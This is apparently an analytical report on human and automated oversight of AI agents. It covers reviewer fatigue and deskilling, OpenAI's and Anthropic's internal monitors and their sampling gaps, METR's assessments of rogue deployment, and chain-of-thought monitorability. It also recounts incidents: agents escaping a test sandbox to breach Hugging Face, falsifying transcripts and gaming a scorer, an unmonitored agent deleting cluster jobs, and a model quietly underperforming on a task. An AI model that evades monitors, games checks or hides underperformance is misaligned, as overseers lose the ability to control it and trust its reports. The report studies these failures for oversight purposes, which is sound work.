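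Participants talked most about reviewing the agent's code. Review was slow because they hadn't written the code themselves, and because they had to reread it after every correction in case the agent had changed something else. One participant still read and approved every line. Others relied on shortcuts, and Dhanorkar and colleagues describe four.

Many treated the agreed plan as a faithful account of what the agent had done. That fails when the agent departs from the plan, as the agent in the biology laboratory did when it used one fly to represent the whole group. Many also took passing tests as proof that the code was correct, but the silent defects in *Looks Fine to Me* show that code can pass its tests and still be wrong. One programmer argued that with good enough tests, nobody would need to read the code. That may be right, but someone would then have to review the tests just as carefully.

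As another shortcut, participants skimmed function names or the agent's summary of its changes, although the summary can be wrong in the same way as the work. They tended to trust the agent most on subjects they knew least about. One participant, who hadn't known the programming language Go a month earlier, had shipped a feature written in it after reading every line and finding that it looked fine. Another gave the same request to two agents and felt safer when they agreed, but agreement helps only if the two don't make the same mistakes.

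Dhanorkar and colleagues call these shortcuts necessary adaptations rather than laziness. That seems fair, since checking everything uses up much of the time the agent saves. But a shortcut is reasonable only if its user knows which mistakes it lets through, and the confident participants in *Looks Fine to Me* mostly didn't.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept what an automated system suggests, or to assume that all is well because it raised no alarm, even when contrary evidence is available. *The oversight paradox*, a World Economic Forum opinion article, cites flight-simulator studies in which professional pilots overlooked problems the system had missed or followed faulty prompts without cross-checking. Error rates were around 55% in scenarios where the pilots could have looked up the information they needed.

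Some of this lack of checking is a sensible response to a reliable system. In *Looks Fine to Me*, people who fixed a silent defect spent 10.8 minutes on the task, while those who didn't spent 5.8. Some of the extra time must have gone into the repair, but suppose that careful checking adds five minutes per task. That is 15 minutes of checking per defect if one task in three has a defect, as in the experiment, but more than eight hours if one in a hundred does. Few people will keep that up, which is why Passi and Singh warn that very reliable agents can be harder to oversee than unreliable ones.

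A falling catch rate doesn't necessarily mean more harm, because the agent may also be making fewer mistakes. If a third of tasks contain a defect and the reviewer catches 39% of them, about 20 defects per hundred tasks get through. By comparison, a reviewer who catches nothing lets through only one defect per hundred tasks if the agent makes only one. The danger is that the operator still relies on the reviewer to catch mistakes, and so gives the agent riskier work or much more work.

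A visible mistake can make people more careful, but perhaps not for long. In *Looks Fine to Me*, participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a task with an obvious failure. When a correct task came in between, they fixed 1 of 11. That group had only six people, so the difference may be much smaller than it looks.

### Loss of skill

Automation bias makes people look less carefully. Loss of skill is potentially worse, because people who no longer know the work can miss a mistake even when they look carefully. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this as an irony of automation, in which the machine takes over the routine practice people need to be able to step in when it fails.

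The best-known recent evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can mark suspicious spots on the doctor's screen. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021 (*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, 2025). From then on, the system switched on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done in the three months before the system was introduced with those done without AI in the three months after. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

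Before the doctors had the AI, they found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 procedures (28.4%). Afterwards, on days without AI, they did so in 145 of 648 procedures (22.4%). The rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and an association with AI exposure remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

This was an observational study with no comparison group of doctors who never used AI, so other changes that winter could have contributed to the fall. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the free capacity for patients on their waiting lists. They carried out 1,382 procedures in the second period, up from 795 in the first, so the doctors were busier and may have seen different kinds of patients. The fall was also largest at the two centres with the highest initial rates, which would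 happen if those rates had been high partly by luck. The number of advanced adenomas per procedure hardly changed.

In the same study, on days with AI in the second period, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of procedures, still below the 28.4% from before they had any AI. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors' own performance had dropped and that the AI only partly made up for it. But the same pattern would appear if patients had fewer adenomas or doctors were more hurried in the second period. The difference could also be due to chance.

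A later trial in Norway found no lasting loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of AI. The experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of procedures before using AI and 27.2% after they stopped. With over a thousand procedures in each period, a fall of six points would probably have shown up. Inexperienced doctors found more polyps with AI, but their results afterwards didn't differ significantly from those at the start. Some of them did very few procedures in the last period, so the evidence about them is weaker.

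The two studies may both be right. The Norwegian doctors had stopped using AI altogether, while the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect in Poland could disappear once doctors stop using AI. In that case, the Polish doctors had become used to having help but had not lost their skill. This would be reassuring for people who go back to working alone, but less so for people who oversee an AI system, because they work with it every day.

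Neither study tested whether doctors noticed the AI's mistakes, so the link to oversight is indirect. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of skill loss among clinicians only in the Polish study. An editorial on a separate three-year colonoscopy study took the opposite view in its title, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*. But doctors may improve through practice over three years, which could hide any loss of skill. Long-term skill loss among people who oversee AI is plausible, but the evidence for it is much weaker than for lapses of attention.

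### Does oversight degrade the overseer?

Mitchell and colleagues think the way companies design and deploy agents weakens users' ability to catch mistakes. An agent produces more material than its user can read, and asks for approval so often that she stops paying attention. Because it also does the work she used to do, she gradually loses the knowledge she needs to judge that work. The researchers add that companies train agents on signals such as user approval. A tired user approves whatever reads smoothly, so training could reward confident summaries and oversimplified plans, which are even easier to approve without thinking.

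This position paper draws on other people's experiments. The first step is well supported, including by *Looks Fine to Me*. Evidence for the second is mixed, as described above. Mitchell and colleagues present the third as a possibility and propose looking for it by tracking whether an agent's style becomes more confident or easier to skim as its user tires. Passi is also an author of the interview study and of the Data & Society report with Singh, so agreement among the three is weaker evidence than it would be from separate teams.

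One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine gives people something to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that people must authorise, and that agents are improving too quickly for people to catch up. The first point is stronger than the second, because people can learn to check better within a single session if someone shows them what they missed, as the second half of *Looks Fine to Me* suggests. In ordinary work, though, they may never find out what they missed.

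Mitchell and colleagues propose changes to how review is organized as well as to the interface. A reviewer could write down her own judgement before she sees the agent's. Operators could plant known errors to test whether reviewers notice them, rotate people between tasks, and have them regularly do the work without AI. The paper also says that people who benefit from an approval shouldn't be reviewers, and that operators should drop output targets that punish careful checking. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that measuring reviewers' performance is a form of workplace surveillance, and that a measure can stop being useful once people try to score well on it.

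### Whether better design helps

The best argument against this pessimism is that people oversee agents better when they have something worth reading, which most agents don't give them. Claude Code users rejected plans far more often than permission prompts, and the programmers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed chose to focus their effort on plans. A plan is short, comes before any damage, and concerns what the user wants, which the user knows better than anyone. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) likewise recommends interfaces that let people examine how an agent has understood its task, because making its actions visible doesn't ensure effective oversight.

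Reviewing an agent's plan works best for catching misunderstandings of the task. It does little to catch mistakes in carrying out the plan, since an agent can plan to subtract refunds and then write code that ignores them. People therefore still need a good way to check the result.

Passi and Singh ask companies that build agents to let users click on part of a result to see the steps behind it. They also want clearer controls for limiting an agent before it starts, and displays that show what a particular user needs instead of the full log. They think operators should secure access to incident records and the right to an independent review. They also want operators to give overseers time, training and the authority to stop an agent, and to add review by teams and the whole organisation so that the burden doesn't rest on individual users.

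A selective display makes one kind of mistake easy to see, but someone has to anticipate that kind first. The biology laboratory used one when classifying the leg movements of a walking fly. A researcher plotted the positions of the left and right front legs, which should rise and fall alternately. If the lines don't alternate, he can see at a glance that something has gone wrong. But when an agent moves data between two programming languages, one of which counts from zero and the other from one, every label can shift by a single video frame, and the plot still looks normal.

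There is little evidence that redesigning an interface helps people catch more of an agent's mistakes. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested an interface that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster and became more confident, but they weren't meaningfully more accurate. Faster checking is useful, but the added confidence is a drawback if it leads people to stop looking sooner. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Langer and Baum (2026) followed eight tutors who oversaw an AI learning assistant for three months, and concluded that interface design can support some aspects of oversight work but not others.

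Research on AI advice is more encouraging. Dissanayake and colleagues cite earlier work on "cognitive forcing", which makes people think about a problem before or while they receive the AI's help and can reduce their reliance on wrong answers. Mitchell and colleagues note that users may like systems that do this less, which gives companies a reason not to build them.

The largest improvement for coding agents came from feedback. Halfway through *Looks Fine to Me*, the researchers showed participants how their first three solutions had done. Participants then fixed 51% of silent defects (18 of 35), up from 28% (10 of 36). They did extra checks about as often as before but recognised the defect more often. The study had no group without feedback, so practice may explain part of the rise. One participant also said that the results had made them suspect a trap. Those who still missed a defect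 after the feedback remained confident, rating their confidence 3.94 out of 5 on average.

If the feedback did cause the improvement, operators could provide it in ordinary work by planting errors and telling reviewers which ones they missed. They would probably have to do so often, because the effect of a visible failure seemed to fade quickly.

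## How AI companies monitor the agents they use themselves

AI companies use their own agents so heavily that their staff couldn't review everything the agents do. The companies have other AI models read the records and pass the suspicious ones to people. This review mostly happens after the agent has acted. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published figures for how much of their agents' activity the monitors examine. It is harder to tell how much the monitors miss, and outside researchers have found weaknesses in both companies' monitoring.

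### Why internal use matters

AI developers have access to their newest models before anyone else, and some of those models are never released. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) explains that the company used Claude Opus 4.6 internally before releasing it. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that in August Anthropic disclosed an internal model, called Model 2, that it doesn't plan to release and that appears to be more powerful than its top Mythos models.

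These agents also have unusual access. Opus 4.6 worked on research, model training, security and safeguards, sometimes with no human operator. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* says that a year earlier the company would have refused to give Claude enough access to take down an internal service, and that such access is now routine. It also says that failures have become less likely, while the damage a failure could do keeps growing. Whether the total risk rises or falls depends on which changes faster.

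At an AI developer, the harm can also outlast the agent that caused it. An agent that helps train the next model could corrupt that model's training data, and one that does safety research could alter results the company relies on. The February report calls serious harm of this kind "highly plausible" if models routinely do significant technical work with very little human oversight, though the harm would also depend on whether the models had dangerous goals and how well the company monitored them. Anthropic rated the risk "very low but not negligible" in February and raised the rating to "low" in August, citing recent cybersecurity incidents.

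### OpenAI's monitor

In March 2026, OpenAI announced in *How we monitor internal coding agents for misalignment* that it was monitoring 99.9% of its internal coding traffic. Most of the unmonitored 0.1% came from custom or local setups. Misalignment here means a model acting against what its user or developer intended. The monitor, then GPT-5.4 Thinking, reads everything the agent saw, the commands it ran, and the reasoning it wrote along the way. The more serious cases go to a person within 30 minutes.

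SecurityBrief New Zealand reported that the system examined tens of millions of coding runs over five months. None triggered the highest severity level, which OpenAI reserves for rare behaviour such as coherent scheming. About 1,000 triggered a moderate alert, many of them from staff deliberately testing the system. That is at most about one moderate alert per 20,000 runs, if "tens of millions" means at least 20 million. OpenAI found that its models could be too eager to work around restrictions to finish a task, but it saw no sabotage.

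A low alert rate is reassuring only if the monitor catches a high share of problems. As evidence that its monitor does, OpenAI says it flagged every interaction that employees had reported, as well as others they hadn't. But employees report what they notice, and participants in *Looks Fine to Me* failed to fix most silent defects even when they were looking for mistakes. The comparison therefore mostly tests the monitor on easy cases. Planting artificial attacks in the records, as Apollo Research did with auto mode, is a better test, provided the attacks resemble what a misaligned model would do.

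Another worry is that a model monitoring copies of itself may share their blind spots, and a scheming model might not report its own schemes. OpenAI's researchers accept that this needs watching. They think the company's strongest models are the best monitors for now, because the misbehaviour they see is an obsession with completing the task, and they run older models alongside as a further check. That is a reasonable answer for the failures OpenAI has seen so far, but it's less convincing for a failure that the monitor would have a reason to hide.

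A monitor with a thirty-minute delay is fast enough to interrupt a plan that takes days, but too slow to stop a deletion. Many agents would finish before anyone looked, since the median turn in Claude Code lasts about 45 seconds. A faster monitor could eventually check actions before they happen, but in March OpenAI's monitor reviewed them only afterwards.

In October, METR estimated that OpenAI's monitoring system could examine only about 75% to 94% of what the company's internal agents did when they ran on GPT-5.5 or a stronger model, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026). METR is a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities and assesses companies' safeguards. Its estimate doesn't show that coverage fell after March, because OpenAI's 99.9% was a share of coding traffic, while METR counted agent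 traffic from the strongest models, whatever the work. METR's measure seems better for judging the risk from internal agents. METR also found several vulnerabilities in the monitoring. OpenAI says it has patched all those that affected its production safeguards, but METR hasn't verified this.

### What Anthropic examines

Anthropic monitors all of some types of traffic from the agents it uses internally, and a sample of the rest. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) describes the two monitors in use on 15 July. One runs on Claude Opus 4.6 and reads only what the agent wrote, including its reasoning. The other runs on Claude Opus 4.8 and also reads the prompt, which contains the agent's instructions and the material it was given. *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes the coverage figures, and a cybersecurity blog post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026),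 breaks them down by type of traffic.

| Internal traffic | What the monitor reads | Share examined |
|---|---|---|
| Output with extended reasoning, from the most common agent software | Output only | 100% |
| Other output with extended reasoning and signs of tool use | Output only | 5% |
| Possibly high-impact actions in the most common coding agents | Prompt and output | 25% |
| Other traffic with signs of tool use | Prompt and output | 0.2% |
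| All traffic | Prompt and output | 0.02%, inconsistently |

The rows overlap. A high-impact action by a common coding agent will often fall under both the 100% and the 25%, and the fuller monitor also examines everything that the output-only monitor flags. The 100% covers most, but not all, internal users, and it belongs to a monitor that has no access to the user's request. The tests of auto mode showed that whether an action is harmful often depends on that request. Anthropic also leaves some non-coding work out of the monitoring, although it keeps logs of most of that work.

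A second stage then filters out common false alarms from the flagged records and summarises the rest. Researchers read about 50 runs a week by hand. Mowshowitz reports that the filter cuts false alarms about 185-fold, but that in two cases it also removed most of the true positives. If most of the 50 are false alarms and the same ratio holds in everyday use, people would have to read about 9,000 runs a week without the filter. Anthropic also accepted more missed true positives in exchange for fewer false alarms in auto mode. Avoiding this tradeoff would require a more accurate first stage or many more readers.

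Anthropic is unusually open about the gaps in its monitoring system. It says the system has simple weaknesses, and that a model with enough awareness of its situation could in principle predict some of what goes unexamined. It left the specifics out of the public version to keep them out of search results and training data. When Anthropic asked its models to guess the most important weaknesses, none named the withheld ones. That is mildly reassuring, but a model that meant to exploit a weakness would have good reason not to mention it.

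A METR researcher also spent three weeks at Anthropic in February and March testing the system. The researcher found several new vulnerabilities, none as severe as those Anthropic already knew about. Anthropic has since patched some of the new ones. Mowshowitz first took the severity finding as good news, then realised it meant the known vulnerabilities were worse.

### How often an act must recur to be seen

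Anthropic argues that sampling is enough for most purposes. According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a summary of the August report, a misaligned model would probably attempt something harmful many times. Many of those attempts would occur in monitored traffic, the monitors would detect at least one, and the company would then act on it.

How well this works depends on the sampling rate. If a monitor examines a random share *p* of actions and recognizes every harmful one it examines, the chance that it sees none of *n* harmful acts is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At a rate of 0.2%, it would take about 346 harmful acts for the monitor to have an even chance of seeing at least one, since 0.998³⁴⁶ ≈ 0.5.

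| Share examined | Repeats for an even chance of one sighting | Repeats for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3 | 11 |
| 5% | 14 | 59 |
| 0.2% | about 346 | about 1,500 |
| 0.02% | about 3,465 | about 15,000 |

Real monitors do miss things. If this one caught only half of the harmful acts it examined, the 346 would become 693.

An agent usually sends the whole conversation so far with each new request, so a monitor that reads prompts can detect an earlier act when it samples a later request. If 100 more requests follow a harmful act, the chance that the monitor samples at least one request containing it rises from 0.2% to about 18%. This repetition may also explain why roughly half of the text from agent software reaches the fuller monitor at some point, even though that monitor samples only a quarter of high-impact actions.

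So Anthropic's argument is fairly good for bad habits, since one that shows up in thousands of sessions would probably come to light even at 0.2%. It's weak for an act that a model needs to do only once. Anthropic separately argues that it would probably catch irreversible threats, such as a model copying itself out of the company, before they caused harm. Mowshowitz isn't convinced that it could reliably do so with future models.

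The arithmetic also assumes that harmful acts are spread evenly over monitored and unmonitored traffic. A model that could tell which traffic nobody reads could repeatedly act harmfully there without being caught. Mowshowitz therefore recommends giving every output a small random chance of being examined, however harmless it looks. The 0.02% row comes close to this, but Anthropic admits that it doesn't apply the
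 practice consistently. The table may understate current coverage, because Anthropic said on 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), that it had extended this monitoring to most other internal use of its frontier agents.

### Agents that nobody was monitoring

The August report describes a case where the sampling rate was effectively zero. An Anthropic employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. The company wasn't logging this employee's use of AI, and the monitors didn't cover it. Because of outdated instructions, the agent started more agents in bypass mode, and those also ran unmonitored. One of them deleted a large number of other jobs on the cluster.

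People found the agents because they noticed the missing jobs. Anthropic thinks the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but it can't confirm this because there is no monitoring record. The company has since added controls that would very likely have stopped the agents from skipping permission checks, but its monitoring still doesn't cover all employees or all use of sensitive clusters.

This case was detectable because the agent caused damage. If it had instead copied files or changed a setting, it might have gone unnoticed. It is therefore hard to say how unusual the case was, since similar agents that broke nothing wouldn't have been discovered in the same way.

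A second failure in the report involved people using the models, not agents, and lasted much longer, going undetected for eleven months. From May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers that block dangerous biology requests were off for contractors who rate Claude's answers. About 50,000 people took part in some 133 million exchanges. The setting that turned off the classifiers also stopped the system from recording what they would have flagged, so nothing reached a reviewer. Anthropic later had a model search the transcripts it had kept and found no evidence of concerning misuse, so the consequences seem to have been minor.

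### METR's assessment of four companies

Most of what the public knows about internal monitoring comes from the companies themselves. The broadest outside check so far is METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, and told it how they used and monitored AI internally.

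METR asked whether agents inside these companies could start a rogue deployment, its term for a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. It looked for means, motive and opportunity, as criminal investigators do.

The means are the agents' capabilities. Where progress was easy to check, as in rewriting existing software or finding security flaws, agents completed projects that would take human experts days or weeks. To stay hidden, an agent would need strategic judgement, stealth and the ability to anticipate an opponent. Agents were markedly weaker at these skills, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026).

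METR found that agents routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish hard tasks, or to appear to have finished them. But it knew of no agent that had taken egregious action to gain long-term power outside artificial scenarios. An agent could still start a small rogue deployment for a mundane reason, such as getting more computing time for its task.

As for opportunity, METR found that monitoring systems in use had caught many cases of harmful behaviour, but that they varied in quality and could be disabled or fooled.

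METR concluded that agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments in February and March 2026. They couldn't have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept one going against a high-priority effort to shut it down. By the first section's standard, control was weak in places but not lost, because people could still have regained it once they started looking. But something has to trigger an investigation, and in Anthropic's unmonitored-agent case the trigger was an accident.

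"Plausibly" is also a much weaker claim than "probably", and METR didn't estimate a probability. METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months as the models improved, and tentatively planned another assessment for late 2026. The finding that agents couldn't hide a large deployment is now about nine months old and applies to weaker models than the companies have today.

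METR openly describes the limits of the exercise. No company could veto the report, an improvement on earlier arrangements. But each could silently withdraw any time before it approved the release of its information, so readers can't know whether a fifth company took part and left. Companies could also redact or anonymise what they shared, and METR mentioned only the redactions it judged highly relevant to its conclusions. It tried not to invite comparisons between companies, so the report doesn't show whose monitoring was weakest. METR also left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solid nor important to its conclusion, and it acknowledges that its need for good relations with the companies influenced such decisions.

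These limits probably make the report somewhat more favorable to the companies than a compulsory inspection would have been, but they give little reason to doubt the weaknesses it reports.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk rating

METR reviewed Anthropic again in October. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined the company's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. This was a lighter review, based only on Anthropic's internal version of the August report. Anthropic could have redacted or blocked the review, but it made no redactions, and METR didn't change its conclusions.

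Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but they thought the risk was low mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do catastrophic harm, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

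The reason for the low rating matters as much as the rating, because a company can keep its safeguards as its models improve but will lose any protection that came from their weakness. If Jurkovic and colleagues are right, the risk will rise with each generation unless monitoring and alignment improve fast enough to replace that protection. Anthropic's own rating rose from "very low" to "low" in six months, although the company said its arguments probably still supported "very low".

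### Why readable reasoning helps

Current models usually write out their reasoning in ordinary language before acting. A monitor can read this reasoning, called a chain of thought, as well as watch what the agent does. A command that deletes a folder looks the same whether the agent is tidying up or destroying evidence, but the reasoning may show which it is doing.

METR found that the most advanced models depended on written reasoning for hard tasks. The models' design doesn't let them carry out long chains of reasoning without writing something down. A model planning an elaborate deception would therefore probably have to write some of the plan where a monitor could read it. A METR researcher testing Anthropic's monitors got past them with modest effort, but METR thinks that monitors with access to the researcher's notes and brainstorming would have caught the attempt almost immediately.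 METR therefore believes that a current model would find it very hard to do the same.

This advantage depends on how developers train the models. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and the training process strengthens whatever behavior earned a high score. If the score depends only on the result, training doesn't reward the model for making its reasoning look good. But if the grader also sees the reasoning, the model may learn to write reasoning that scores well. It could then keep cheating without mentioning it, and a monitor that reads the reasoning would miss the cheating.

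Anthropic tries to keep its models' reasoning out of the grading during training but has repeatedly included it by accident. The August report estimates the share of training episodes affected for several models.

| Model | Training episodes in which grading was exposed to the reasoning |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.2% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 5.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.27% |
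| Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 | 2.7% |

These percentages don't measure the damage, which depends on what the grader rewarded. A grader that ignored the reasoning it could see would have done little harm. But according to Mowshowitz, Anthropic believes the errors made Mythos Preview substantially harder to monitor through its reasoning, although it saw no sign that the reasoning had become less faithful to what the model was doing. Mowshowitz treats the figures as lower bounds because Anthropic had previously believed it had removed almost every source of the problem, and then found more.

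The damage can spread to later models. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* says that developers may use one model's reasoning to start training the next, which could inherit the earlier model's habit of hiding things. Misleading reasoning also makes evidence about the current model less reliable, because researchers may mistake deliberate misbehaviour for an honest error. The post adds that Anthropic didn't rely much on readable reasoning when it argued that its risk was low, so the training errors only weaken that argument to a limited extent, but they do remove a safeguard that Anthropic might have needed later.

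Anthropic traced the problem to several misconfigurations in its training software. In April it froze changes to its training tasks for about a month, rebuilt the system that runs them, and added technical barriers between reasoning and grading. It flagged over 10% of the tasks for various problems and put them back only after fixing them.

Monitoring can cause the same damage if developers use its findings carelessly. Suppose a monitor flags a model for planning to cheat, and the developer trains the model until the flags stop. The model may have stopped cheating, or it may have stopped writing down its plans, and the monitor's results would look the same either way. When Anthropic added a monitor to its training tasks in August, it modified the design so that the model wouldn't have an incentive to evade the monitor. Developers therefore have to avoid training on some of what their monitors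 find, even though training is the most direct way to fix a fault.

### When an agent quietly does worse work

Monitors are better at catching actions that stand out, such as an upload to the wrong place, than at catching sandbagging, in which a model does worse work than it could. Anthropic accepts that sandbagging is inherently hard to detect, according to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*. Mowshowitz expects deliberate sandbagging to be discovered over time. He is less hopeful about poor work caused by a model's lack of motivation, which he thinks already happens to some extent.

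Suppose a model completes 50 of 100 coding tasks when its instructions describe them as ordinary research, but only 45 when they describe the same tasks as safety research. If the difference is entirely due to the description, a monitor should flag only five of the 55 failures on the safety version. The rest are ordinary failures, and a model that gives up on a hard problem for a bad reason can look much like one that gives up for a good reason. A monitor that reads one run at a time also can't compare how the model performs under the two descriptions.

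A model that quietly does poor work would do more damage than one that openly refuses, because researchers may conclude that a promising safety method doesn't work. After an open refusal, they know that they need to do the task another way.

In a similar case at Anthropic, staff asked Claude to look for new kinds of training data that would make a model misaligned. Claude improved the existing methods but wouldn't invent new ones, which staff discovered three days later when someone went through the notebook by hand. Mowshowitz thinks Claude had good reason to be uncomfortable with the request, and he blames the company's process more than the model. He agrees that a model that is going to refuse should say so.

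A developer could look for sandbagging by giving a model the same tasks under different descriptions and comparing its average performance, which would show a gap even when no single run looked wrong. But the developer would first have to think of the right comparison, then run many tasks under both descriptions. The result would show only that some of the work was worse, and researchers would still have to find out which earlier experiments sandbagging had affected.

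## AI agents that broke into outside systems during tests in 2026

AI companies have mostly aimed their internal monitoring at everyday work such as coding. They have watched the tests they run on their own models less closely, and some of the most serious failures of 2026 happened during such tests. Between 21 July and 4 August, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, each disclosed that agents had taken unauthorised action against outside people or organisations during a test. The agents were trying to complete their assigned tasks. The testers took between three days and about three months to discover what had happened.

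All three were running cybersecurity evaluations, which measure how well a model can attack computer systems. Testers want to know what a criminal could do with the model, so they switch off the filters that normally block such work. That leaves the test environment as the main barrier between the agent and real systems.

### OpenAI's agents inside Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing agents on a benchmark called ExploitGym, which required each agent to exploit a software flaw and prove it by retrieving a secret string called a flag. The agents ran in sandboxes with no direct internet access, but they could download software packages through a server on OpenAI's internal network. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents used a previously unknown flaw in that server to reach the internet. They guessed that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, might hold material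 about the benchmark. They got in with login credentials that users had left exposed online, then exploited flaws in Hugging Face's own systems to gain further access.

The agents ran commands on 41 of the server workers that process Hugging Face's datasets, gained administrator-level access to part of its infrastructure, and copied four private code repositories. They did less harm than that access would have allowed. According to the company's forensic timeline, quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets apparently connected with ExploitGym and a similar benchmark. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets. On 28 July, OpenAI (2026) said the agents had also used other people's accounts on four other online services.

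The intrusion into Hugging Face lasted about two and a half days, although some published accounts give four and a half. Both figures come from Hugging Face. The longer one covers its full timeline of about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, but the agents spent the first two days preparing the attack from other people's systems. The shorter one, quoted in skybrian's link post *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, covers only the time inside the company's own infrastructure. OpenAI's log supports the shorter figure, since it first records the agents obtaining internal data from a Hugging Face server early on 11 July.

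Hugging Face was the first to notice the break-in, when an AI system that sorts its security alerts flagged it. Staff closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. Many of the agents had already stopped because their test runs ended on 12 July. The company announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing whose model was responsible. It had tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It instead used an open-weight model, which anyone can download, on its own computers.

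OpenAI realised on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible for the Hugging Face break-in, nine days after it happened. The clue came from a different test on 19 July, in which agents were taking over part of OpenAI's own research infrastructure when unusual account activity set off an alert. Staff investigating the alert found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored online.

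OpenAI had received several earlier warnings.

| Date | What OpenAI noticed | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | Agents leaving messages for each other and reaching the internet without permission | Its report mentions no response |
| 27 June | Agents scanning the internal network during an ExploitGym test | On-call staff advised that stopping the test wasn't necessary |
| 5 July | Agents had gained administrator control of the package server, which had crashed | Took the server offline, rebuilt it and resumed tests on 7 July |
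| 19 July | Unusual account activity linked to the package server | Began stopping the tests about five and a half hours later |

The first three were mainly failures of response, since someone saw the agents misbehaving each time. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for handling incidents hadn't understood why it mattered that agents were communicating with each other. After the repair in early July, agents were back on the internet within about a day of the tests resuming.

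The monitors that OpenAI described in March focused on coding rather than research work such as tests. OpenAI says the system it has since deployed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. That is plausible, although it's easier to catch an attack after studying it. An earlier alert would have helped only if staff had acted on it, and in June they let the test continue.

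### What the outside investigators found

OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety research organisation, to examine how the agents had behaved. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what the investigators found over six days at the company. They had about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged.

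OpenAI had meant to keep these agents isolated from one another, but the agents communicated by leaving notes on the package server. About 1,200 agents used it as a shared message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Greenblatt (2026), in a shorter summary with the same title, attributes roughly 5% of the activity to GPT-5.6 Sol. The main model was an unreleased one that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent.

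Many of the agents had tasks that were probably impossible. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has ever solved. OpenAI found that these 198, or 22% of the benchmark, made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. Within four hours, the agents had found a general way to work out the correct flags, but they believed the automated scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify any agent that hadn't earned its flag properly. Hundreds of them broke into Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could get around this check. As Wijk and colleagues understand it, OpenAI had never built the check, so the cheat would have worked.

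OpenAI and Hugging Face had both described the attack as an attempt to steal the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues' explanation seems better supported, because it is based on the agents' reasoning, whereas Hugging Face had to infer a motive from the agents' actions. However, some agents did join the attack to find solutions to their own tasks.

The agents also worked on ways to falsify their own transcripts, and got a record to show one command while they ran another. More than 96 of the transcripts (over 7%) contained such falsifications, although all of them were small tests that were easy to notice. The agents were mostly trying to fool the automated scorer and rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people, but a falsified transcript could mislead a person or a monitor just as easily. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it saw affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately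 read, which is hard to reconcile with the 7% unless the two findings refer to different records.

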